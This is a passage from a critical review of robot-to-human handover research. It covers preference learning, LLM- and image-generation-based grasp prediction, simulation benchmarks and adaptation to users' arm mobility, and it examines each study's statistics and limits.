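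That link may not hold for real robots. In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) showed online participants videos of a person working with a Sawyer arm, the model that Gupte and colleagues used. About 50 people rated videos in which the human was idle for 86%, 83% or 73% of the time. On seven of eight statements about fluency, the ratings favoured there being no difference between the videos. On the eighth, people rated the human as more important to the team when the human was busier. Changing the delay also had little effect, although there was weak evidence that people found the robot more cooperative when the delay was shorter.

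In Gupte and colleagues' study, people agreed that fluency had improved, with an average rating of 5.59 out of 7. But changes in delay and idle time barely correlated with perceived fluency (r=−0.09 and r=0.10, respectively). With 30 people, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a faster arm and a lighter pull shorten a handover whether or not the person likes them, so shorter times aren't enough to show that the tuning matched people's preferences.

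Practice could have produced some of the improvement as well. Most participants had never used a robot, and the handovers measured before tuning were their first five. By the second measurement, they had done more than 40. A control group that took the object just as often at fixed settings would have shown how much people speed up without tuning.

### What people thought of the procedure

People found the procedure very easy to understand (6.59 out of 7) and not much work (2.68), and 26 of the 30 said they might use it again. This ease of use is an advantage over sliders, which Cakmak and colleagues' participants used to pose HERB. Gupte and colleagues cite another study in which people who tuned handovers with sliders asked for something more accessible.

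Of the other four participants, one ended up with a handover they didn't want, two found the process too repetitive or not enjoyable, and one felt that the robot hadn't responded to their feedback. Options that were "too fast" or that "came too close" also startled a few people. The algorithm makes this likely because its first question about each setting always includes both extremes. Starting near the middle and working outwards would be safer for a frail person.

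### Ranking whole movements

Dennler and colleagues let people shape the whole movement instead of five named settings. Their robot was a six-jointed arm that handed people a marker, a cup or a spoon. It had a library of 1,000 handover movements, each stored as 50 sets of six joint angles, or 300 numbers. Learning a separate preference for each number would take far more answers than anyone would give.

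The researchers therefore trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then approximately reconstructs the input from them. The network learned to describe each movement with four numbers. These have no preset meanings, so one might mostly track height and another a mixture of reach and wrist angle, depending on what best reconstructs the joint angles.

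The network can leave out things that matter to people. Turning the wrist by 20 degrees changes only one joint angle, so the network loses little accuracy if it ignores the turn. But that turn may determine whether the receiver can reach the cup's handle. The network also had no information about the object or the receiver, so it could represent a preference such as "keep the spoon's handle towards me" only through the arm's joint angles.

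The robot assumes that a movement's reward is a weighted sum of its four numbers:

R = w_1 · φ_1 + w_2 · φ_2 + w_3 · φ_3 + w_4 · φ_4

The features φ describe the movement, and the robot has to learn the weights w for each person. A weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily as a feature increases, so if one feature were height, the formula could describe someone who likes high handovers or low ones, but not someone who likes chest height best.

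In each round, the person watched three movements and ranked them. The robot treats a ranking as two noisy choices, first the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. Suppose the movements are worth 2, 1 and 0. The person has a 67% chance of picking the best one first and then a 73% chance of ordering the other two correctly, so the whole ranking is right 49% of the time and completely reversed only 2% of the time. The robot can learn more from each handover this way than by comparing two movements, because a ranking of three has six possible results instead of two.

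### Three ways to choose the next options

The simplest aim is to learn as much as possible from each ranking. The robot chooses very different movements that it currently predicts the person will like equally, so the ranking shows which ones they prefer. Bestick and colleagues' active method likewise offered the options that would most reduce the robot's uncertainty.

The options don't get any better as the robot learns. Suppose it has correctly learned that someone wants the cup as high as possible and doesn't care how it is tilted. It can already predict how they would rank a high cup and a low one, so it stops testing height. It offers cups at medium height with different tilts, and the person sees three mediocre handovers and concludes that the robot has ignored their earlier choices.

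A second approach searches for good movements directly, using an algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). The algorithm keeps a normal distribution over possible movements and draws the next options from it. After each ranking, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the movements the person ranked highly and widens it in directions that have led to improvement. The options get better over time. But because the algorithm draws them at random from the same distribution, some may look almost the same, and a person who can't tell two movements apart will rank them by chance.

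Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, combines the two ideas. It draws many movements from the cloud, sorts them into three clusters, and has the robot play the movement in its library closest to each cluster's centre. Suppose one of the four numbers were height, and the cloud were centred on 100 centimetres with a standard deviation of 10. Two random draws would be within 5 centimetres of each other 28% of the time. The three cluster centres would be at about 88, 100 and 112 centimetres, which are much easier to tell apart.

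### Better options, but not always better estimates

The researchers first tested the three methods on 100 simulated people whose true weights they knew. Each simulated person ranked four movements in each of 30 rounds. The table shows two scores averaged over those rounds. Accuracy is 1 when the estimated weights point in the same direction as the true ones, and 0 when the two are unrelated. Quality is the average reward of the movements offered.

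| Numbers describing a movement | Accuracy: information only | Accuracy: search only | Accuracy: combined | Quality: information only | Quality: search only | Quality: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

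The combined method always offered the best movements. It also learned the weights most accurately when a movement had 16 or 32 numbers, although its lead over search alone at 16 could be chance (p=.075). With 4 or 8 numbers, it was significantly less accurate than the information method. The real handovers had four numbers, and at that size the information method looks better in these simulations if accuracy is all that matters.

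The gap was smaller in four simulated tasks that also used four numbers: landing a spacecraft, driving a car, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice. Dennler and colleagues conclude that the combined method was at most 0.03 less accurate than the others in all four. But their figures for the voice task are inconsistent. The main results give accuracies of 0.80 for the combined method and 0.85 for the information method, a gap of 0.05, while the appendix gives 0.93 and 0.94 for the same comparison.

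All these simulated people ranked movements by a weighted sum, just as the robot assumed. The simulations therefore can't show what happens when someone wants a medium height or cares about something the four numbers leave out.

### Fourteen people and two robots

Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then used all three methods to teach the arm, and to teach Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to make happy, sad and angry gestures. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same study, adds that people had five minutes with each method. They always taught the marker handover first, then the cup, then the spoon, with the methods in random order, so each person judged each method on a different object.

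| | Information only | Search only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| How much the robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Rank (2 is best, 0 is worst) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

People ranked the combined method significantly higher than both others, and thought the robot adapted more when it used that method. They also found it significantly easier to use than the search-only method, whose options could look alike. They rated it easier than the information method too, but that difference could be chance (p=.22), which makes sense because both methods offer distinct movements.

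These figures combine the handovers with Blossom's gestures. The researchers pooled them because 14 people is a small sample, but the pooled figures can't show how much of the preference came from handovers. A gesture lasts five seconds and people only have to watch it, so they could complete more rankings with Blossom. They may also find it easier to say whether a gesture looks happy than whether an arm's path is comfortable. Separate results for the two robots would have been less certain but more useful.

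### Liking the lesson and liking the result

The study shows that people preferred teaching with the combined method, but not that the robot learned their preferences better that way. People's true preferences are unknown, and the researchers measured only how the teaching felt. One of the statements people rated was "The robot has become more competent over time because of my interaction with it." A robot that offers better movements each round will score well on this statement. A robot using the information method may have an equally good estimate and still score badly, because it keeps offering movements that nobody wants.

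The researchers could have tested the result directly. The interface had a button that played the movement with the highest estimated reward. At the end of the session, people could have compared the best movements from the three methods for the same object, without knowing which was which.

Such a test should also include a much simpler method, in which people watch random movements and keep the best one so far. The interface had a box where they could store their favourite and replace it when they saw a better one. After 30 random movements from the library of 1,000, their favourite would on average be in the top 3%, with no learning. A learning method had little time to do better, because five minutes is enough for at most 33 nine-second movements, or 11 rankings of three, whereas the simulations had allowed 30 rankings.

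The experience of teaching still matters, because people who feel that a robot isn't responding to them, as one participant in Gupte and colleagues' study did, may answer carelessly or give up. As with Bestick and colleagues' awkward offers, the robot could ask its most informative questions at the start and then offer options that visibly improve.

### Nine seconds for everyone

Dennler and colleagues open their paper with the example of someone who wants a robot to hand over an item as quickly as possible. Their own robot couldn't have met that request, because every handover lasted nine seconds. The arm might speed up or slow down along the way, but no ranking could change the total time. In Gupte and colleagues' study, speed was the setting people recognised best and one of those they moved furthest from the middle.

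A fixed duration can also distort what the robot learns about other preferences. An arm that travels 90 centimetres in nine seconds moves twice as fast on average as one that travels 45. Someone who dislikes fast movements would rank the short paths higher, and the robot would infer that they like to take the object close to where the arm starts. They might prefer the longer path at a slower speed, but none of the 1,000 movements combined the two.

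Gupte and colleagues let participants change the speed and the pull, but not the object's angle or the arm's path. Dennler and colleagues let participants choose among many paths but not durations, and the four numbers don't describe grip or release. A person who knows that the robot is adjusting its speed can complain that the fastest option is too slow. If the robot is adjusting four unnamed numbers, the person may only sense that something is wrong, and neither they nor the researchers can easily tell which preference is missing.

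Dennler and colleagues' robot also had to learn each new object from scratch, so what it learned from the cup didn't help with the spoon. At five minutes per object, teaching it 20 kitchen items would take an hour and 40 minutes. The researchers suggest learning descriptions of movements that can be reused across tasks. They also note that people with limited mobility, who might benefit most from such a robot, may have to answer using eye movements, their voice or a sip-and-puff tube, which could make each ranking slower and less reliable.

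## Predicting preferences from the object, the task and the receiver's arm mobility

Teaching a robot one object at a time is slow, and someone may want a spoon before the robot has been taught to hand one over. The robot could instead predict a good handover from the object, what the person will do with it and how well they can move their arm. These predictions are based on what people in general do or like, so they can be wrong for a particular receiver. But the robot can use them from the first handover, and they may also work for objects it has never handed to anyone.

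A language model can make part of this prediction from general knowledge. In *LLM-Handover* (Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts which part of an object the person will hold during their task and chooses a robot grasp that leaves that part free. The robot then points the free part at the person. Fourteen people did seven tasks with objects they received this way, and twelve preferred the system to GraspGPT, an earlier method that doesn't consider what the receiver will do next (p=.01). Participants had to change their grip before starting the task in 14% of handovers, compared with 36% for GraspGPT.

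### Predicting the hand from generated pictures

People can grip a handle in different ways, even when the robot points it toward them. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, from the same laboratory, predict how the receiver's whole hand will grip the object. Their system, GENESIS-Handover, runs on a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. An operator names the object and the task, and the robot photographs the object. Because the operator supplies the task, the robot only has to predict how the person will hold the object while doing it.

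A language model first writes short descriptions of different ways to grip the object for that task. For each description, an image generator draws a right hand using the object from the photograph. The system then estimates the shape of the drawn hand and how far away each part of the scene is. In a picture, a small mug close up can look the same as a large one further away, so the system uses the hand to set the scale. Finally, it lines up a three-dimensional model of the real object with the drawn object. Each picture yields one hypothesis about the shape of the hand and the position and angle of the object in it.

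When the robot reaches the person, it looks at their hand and compares it with the hand in each hypothesis:

D_i = sum over all joints k of |J_k − J_k,i|²

Here J_k is the position of joint *k* in the person's hand, measured from the wrist, and J_k,i is the position of the same joint in hypothesis *i*. The robot picks the hypothesis with the smallest D. Suppose the fingers hook through a mug's handle in the first hypothesis and wrap around the mug in the second. If five of the person's finger joints are each 2 centimetres from their positions in the first and 4 centimetres from their positions in the second, and all other joints match, D is 20 square centimetres for the first and 80 for the second, so the robot chooses the handle. It keeps this choice while moving the mug to follow the person's hand, so that the mug arrives at the predicted angle to the palm.

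The generated grasps are fairly realistic. For 12 objects, the typical generated grasp was 8 to 14 millimetres from the nearest recorded human grasp. In a slightly larger set of 140 generated grasps, 16 would probably have made the handover fail, mostly because the system had misaligned the object, for example back to front.

### Twelve people and five tasks

Twelve people received a mug, a ladle, a screwdriver, a hammer and a paintbrush from both GENESIS-Handover and AFT-Handover, the laboratory's previous system, and used each object straight away. Both systems chose the robot's grasp the same way, but AFT-Handover used a fixed rule to turn the object so that the person could reach the part they needed. GENESIS-Handover generated only two hypotheses per object to keep the computing time similar.

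Ten of the 12 participants thought GENESIS-Handover presented objects in a way better suited to the task than the fixed rule did (p=.04). Eight preferred it overall, but a split at least that uneven would occur 39% of the time if nobody had a preference. All eight were among those ten, and the other two preferred the fixed rule, so people can think a robot's handovers suit the task better without liking them more.

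The researchers also watched videos of the handovers, without knowing which system had produced each one, and classified how much the person had to adjust before using the object.

| Adjustment before use | GENESIS-Handover | AFT-Handover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 |
| Small | 30 | 28 |
| Big | 11 | 21 |
| Could not use the object normally | 3 | 5 |

This is the best evidence for the new system, because it doesn't depend on what participants thought of the robot. Even so, people had to adjust something in 41 of the 60 handovers. They rated only the paintbrush as significantly easier to use straight away (p=.04). With five objects to compare, at least one p-value this low would turn up by chance about 18% of the time.

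Ratings of safety and comfort, timing and predictability did not differ significantly. Better prediction of the hand doesn't fix the robot's slow movement and reactions, which about three quarters of participants named as a main limitation, or the uncertainty about when it would let go, which just as many reported.

### Whether looking at the hand helped

GENESIS-Handover may have done better because it took each person's hand into account, or because the generated pictures show how people typically hold a tool. Only the first explanation would mean that it adapted to the individual.

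Scheidemann and colleagues later checked the robot's choices on recordings, this time with ten hypotheses per object and some extra participants. The camera captured the hand at the moment of transfer in only 37 of 85 handovers. In these, the method picked the hypothesis closest to the person's final grasp just under half the time, much better than the one in ten expected by chance. But its average error in hand shape was only 16% lower than a random pick's, probably because many hypotheses had similar hand shapes.

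People noticed the clearest benefit with the paintbrush, even though nearly all the paintbrush hypotheses had the same hand shape. That benefit probably came from the pictures, not from looking at the receiver. The study did not include a version that always used the first hypothesis, which would have separated the two explanations.

Hand shape can also fail to show important differences between grips. People make much the same fist whether they hold a hammer near the end of its handle for a hard blow or further up for a more careful one. An open hand may look ready to wrap around the body of the mug when the person intends to take the handle. The method did not pick the best mug hypothesis in any of the seven handovers the researchers could check.

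The mug caused another problem, because the system does not require containers to stay upright. One participant who received it upside down thought this showed that the robot had not understood the task. LLM-Handover also presented the mug upside down, though with the handle correctly facing the person. People had preferred objects the usual way up with HERB, and a rule to keep them that way would avoid this problem.

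### When simulated success is a poor guide

Testing every new prediction method on people is expensive, so researchers would like to do some of the testing in simulation. In R2HandoverSim, Zhang and colleagues apply up to five checks to each predicted handover. The gripper must be able to close on the object, the arm must have a clear path, the object must arrive near the receiver's hand, and the robot must not touch that hand. For objects such as hammers and scissors, the gripper must also keep clear of the part the person needs.

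Each of the 30 people in the study took five objects from a real robot with each of four methods, 600 trials in total, and rated every method from 1 to 5.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success with people | Comfort | Perceived safety | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 73.3% | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 56.7% | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 63.3% | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
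| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 60.0% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

*ContactHandover* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method in the second row. It predicts a map of where people touch an object when they use it, and the robot then avoids gripping those areas and turns them towards the receiver. FC-Handover predicts the receiver's hand and puts the gripper on the opposite side of the object. Handover-VA follows a fixed orientation rule. Intent-Handover comes from the benchmark's own research group. According to *Intent-Handover* (2025), it uses a spoken instruction and a picture of the scene to infer how the person will use the object, then predicts their hand pose from that.

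FC-Handover did worse than Contact-Handover in simulation but better in all three ratings. One reason is that the simulation gave every method exact information about the object and the hand, while real cameras introduced small errors that shifted Contact-Handover's map. The gripper then covered part of the area it was supposed to leave free, so people had to take the object awkwardly, or it slipped.

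The checks also leave out much of what the receiver experiences. They do not test whether the handle points towards the hand, so a hammer can pass the checks with its handle pointing away. The simulated hand stays still, while a real person can twist their wrist to take a badly presented object. This probably helped Handover-VA succeed more often with people than in simulation.

The reversal between Contact-Handover and FC-Handover is less certain than it looks in the table. Contact-Handover succeeded with people in 85 of 150 trials and FC-Handover in 95, and two equally reliable methods would differ by this much about a quarter of the time. The published comparisons of ratings show only that Intent-Handover did significantly better than each of the others. Still, that is enough to show that methods can perform similarly in simulation and differ in how people rate them. Intent-Handover and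 Contact-Handover were less than two percentage points apart in simulation, but 1.3 points apart for comfort on a five-point scale.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the check on whether the gripper leaves the right part free predicts people's opinions better than overall success does, but their figures don't support this. FC-Handover failed the check most often (9.2% of trials with objects the check applied to) but came second with users, while Contact-Handover had the second-lowest failure rate (4.2%) but the lowest comfort rating. Ranking the methods by this check matches people's ratings less well than ranking them by overall success. With only four methods, neither ranking is a reliable guide to what people prefer.

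### Asking for a part or leaving the robot to guess

A robot has less to predict if people can tell it what they want. In *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects*, Chen, Avula and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a person views a cluttered table on a screen and asks for an object while a camera estimates where on the screen they are looking. In scenes that often contained several copies of an object, the robot identified the requested one 48% of the time from the object's name alone, 83% from gaze alone and 96% from both.

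Here, the robot uses speech and gaze to identify which object the person wants, and works out separately how they want to hold it. If the person asks to hold a specific part, as in "Deliver me the frying pan so I can hold the handle", the robot keeps its gripper off that part. Otherwise, it predicts where a person would normally hold the object and looks for a grasp that avoids that area.

The robot chose a correct grasp 92% of the time when the person had specified a part, and 76% of the time when it had to infer one. A grasp counted as correct in the first case if it respected the person's request, and in the second if it left free the area where people conventionally hold that object. If someone wanted to take a mug by the rim but didn't say so, a grasp that left the handle free would still count as correct. The 76% therefore measures agreement with convention, and the share of people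 who got the grasp they wanted could be higher or lower.

Even explicit requests need interpretation. One published example, "Give me the knife by its handle", could mean that the robot should hold the handle or that the person wants to. Chen and colleagues list the person as the holder, but the grammar rule they describe would assign the handle to the robot because "me" follows the verb, so the robot would offer the blade. For a sharp object, it would be safer for the robot to ask again or to present the handle regardless of the grammar rule.

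Requests also saved time, with a handover taking about 43 seconds when the person named a part and 55 seconds when the robot had to predict their hand. Ten people tried the complete system, and their average ratings were above 4 for everything except speed. The study didn't compare the system with another or report separate ratings for requested and inferred grasps, so it doesn't show how much people valued being able to specify a part.

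### Preferences that change with arm mobility

People with limited arm movement may need a different kind of handover. In *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints*, Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues (2021) asked 259 people online about three ways of handing over everyday objects. They recruited 250 through the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk and nine through a Scottish health charity. Respondents chose the animation that best matched their arm mobility, watched a clip of each method, rated all three and picked a favourite.

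The far method held the object 75 centimetres from the person's body with an arbitrary grasp. The middle method held it at 50 centimetres and left the part needed for the next task free. The near method, designed by the researchers, also left that part free but brought the object as close to the person's hand as possible, stopping at least 5 centimetres away.

| Arm mobility | Respondents | Preferred far | Preferred middle | Preferred near |
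|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 179 | 23.5% | 73.7% | 2.8% |
| High to medium | 27 | 23.1% | 65.4% | 11.5% |
| Low to medium | 18 | 7.1% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| Low | 35 | 3.2% | 16.1% | 80.7% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be due to chance. The middle and near methods both suit the next task, so the shift from one to the other mainly reflects how far the person has to reach. In a simulation, the near method also required the least effort from the arm. People with high mobility rated it the most comfortable, but almost none of them chose it. Ardón and colleagues conclude that these people wanted some freedom and preferred to share the effort with the robot. A robot that minimised effort or maximised rated comfort would have given them a handover they didn't want.

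The percentages don't fit the group sizes in the table. They correspond to whole numbers of people only if the groups had 179, 26, 14 and 31 members, or 250 in total. That is nine fewer people than in the table, and nine were recruited through the charity, so the percentages may describe only the Mechanical Turk respondents. If so, they leave out the volunteers whose impairments were easiest to verify.

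Knowing a person's mobility would still help. If a robot used the middle method for everyone, it would give 158 of those 250 people (63%) their favourite. Switching to the near method for the two groups with the lowest mobility would raise the total to 183 (73%). In those two groups, the number who got their favourite would rise from 9 to 34 out of 45. The overall gain is modest because most respondents had high mobility.

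### What 90.8% accuracy means

Ardón and colleagues then trained a system to predict handovers for new objects. It uses a Markov logic network, a set of logical rules with learned weights, to link an object's properties, the task and the person's mobility to a robot grasp and an object pose. Because it groups objects by shape, what it learns about one cylindrical object can apply to another.

Because the survey covered only five objects, the researchers used its percentages to generate 1,398 handovers with 27 other objects. They trained the system on 22 objects and tested it on ten others. A predicted pose counted as correct if it was within 5 millimetres and 2 degrees of the generated answer. The 90.8% is the average accuracy for the pose and the robot's grasp.

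This shows that the system can apply a learned pattern to new shapes very precisely, but not that 90.8% of people would like the result, because nobody received or rated the handovers that served as correct answers. The system is also more precise than most receivers would need, since people in Gupte and colleagues' study could barely notice shifts of a few centimetres.

Even with perfect accuracy, many people would not get their favourite, because the system makes the same prediction for everyone with the same mobility, object and task. About a quarter of respondents disagreed with the majority at their own mobility level. Some of that disagreement may depend on the object, which the system can take into account. The rest reflects personal taste or inconsistent answers, which the robot could learn about only from the person.

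### What an online judgement leaves out

Respondents watched clips and never reached for anything. Someone with a painful shoulder can probably tell from a clip that 75 centimetres is too far, but may not know whether reaching 50 centimetres would hurt, either at first or by the tenth handover. Respondents also couldn't feel how heavy the object would be in a weak hand. The near method most needs a physical test, because it brings a robot gripper close to a person who may not be able to pull their arm away quickly. Ardón and colleagues left in-person studies to future work.

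The survey also relied on people to judge their own mobility. One respondent in the lowest-mobility group wrote about caring for a sister and how useful the robot could be for her. This respondent may have had limited mobility too, or may have answered on the sister's behalf. Carers' opinions are worth collecting, but separately from the preferences of the person who has to take the object.

### Closer is not always easier

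Even when a robot brings an object to a person's hand, the person may still have to use an impaired joint to take it. *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* (Lagomarsino and Tassi, 2025) gives the robot a model of how far each joint of a person's arm can move. The robot uses this model to look for a handover that keeps the impaired joint within its limits and shifts more of the movement to healthy joints. The researchers tested this with ten healthy people, using rigid links to lock the elbow when they stood and the wrist when they sat.

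For the seated participants, the comparison method offered the object at the nearest point the hand could reach without the arm hitting the armrest. That point was higher up, and people raised their arms too far and then had to pull back. With the joint model, they stretched slightly forward and compensated significantly less with their healthy joints. For the standing participants, the comparison method used a position that is comfortable with the elbow bent at a right angle. People with a locked elbow could reach it only by twisting their trunk and lifting their shoulder, so this method was easier to outperform. Participants found it easier to adopt a comfortable posture with the joint model (p=.01) and reported less physical demand (p=.02).

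Locking a healthy elbow for a few minutes doesn't reproduce pain, weakness or the habits people develop after years with an impairment, and it can't show the long-term effects of sparing an arm. Lagomarsino and Tassi warn of "learned non-use", in which people gradually stop using an impaired arm and its condition gets worse. Their robot therefore encourages people to use whatever movement they still have. This may conflict with the survey, in which people with low mobility gave high priority to having the robot do more of the moving. A robot that follows this preference could make handovers easier now but harder in the long term. The person should decide whether to accept that, ideally with advice from a therapist.

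The joint model also requires someone to tell the robot how restricted each joint is. In *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers*, Semeraro, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) had the robot estimate these restrictions by offering a mug in up to 25 random positions and measuring the receiver's arm posture each time. The robot updated its estimates much as Bestick and colleagues' robot did with neutral postures.

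In simulation, the average error was between 0.05 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 (unrestricted) to 1 (the most restricted the model allows). But the simulated person chose postures by exactly the rule the robot assumed, and the robot still needed all 25 handovers in about 73% of the 1,600 cases. Twenty-five handovers is a lot of reaching for someone recovering from an injury, especially if some positions are out of reach.

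The only physical test involved one healthy man who acted out the impairments, with a harness to restrict his elbow. When his elbow was free and his shoulder had little or no restriction, the robot's estimate for the elbow was off by about 0.4. He could reach most positions by moving his shoulder, so he rarely had to bend or straighten his elbow very far, and the robot had little evidence that he could. If the robot then chose handovers that spared the elbow, it would collect even less of this evidence.
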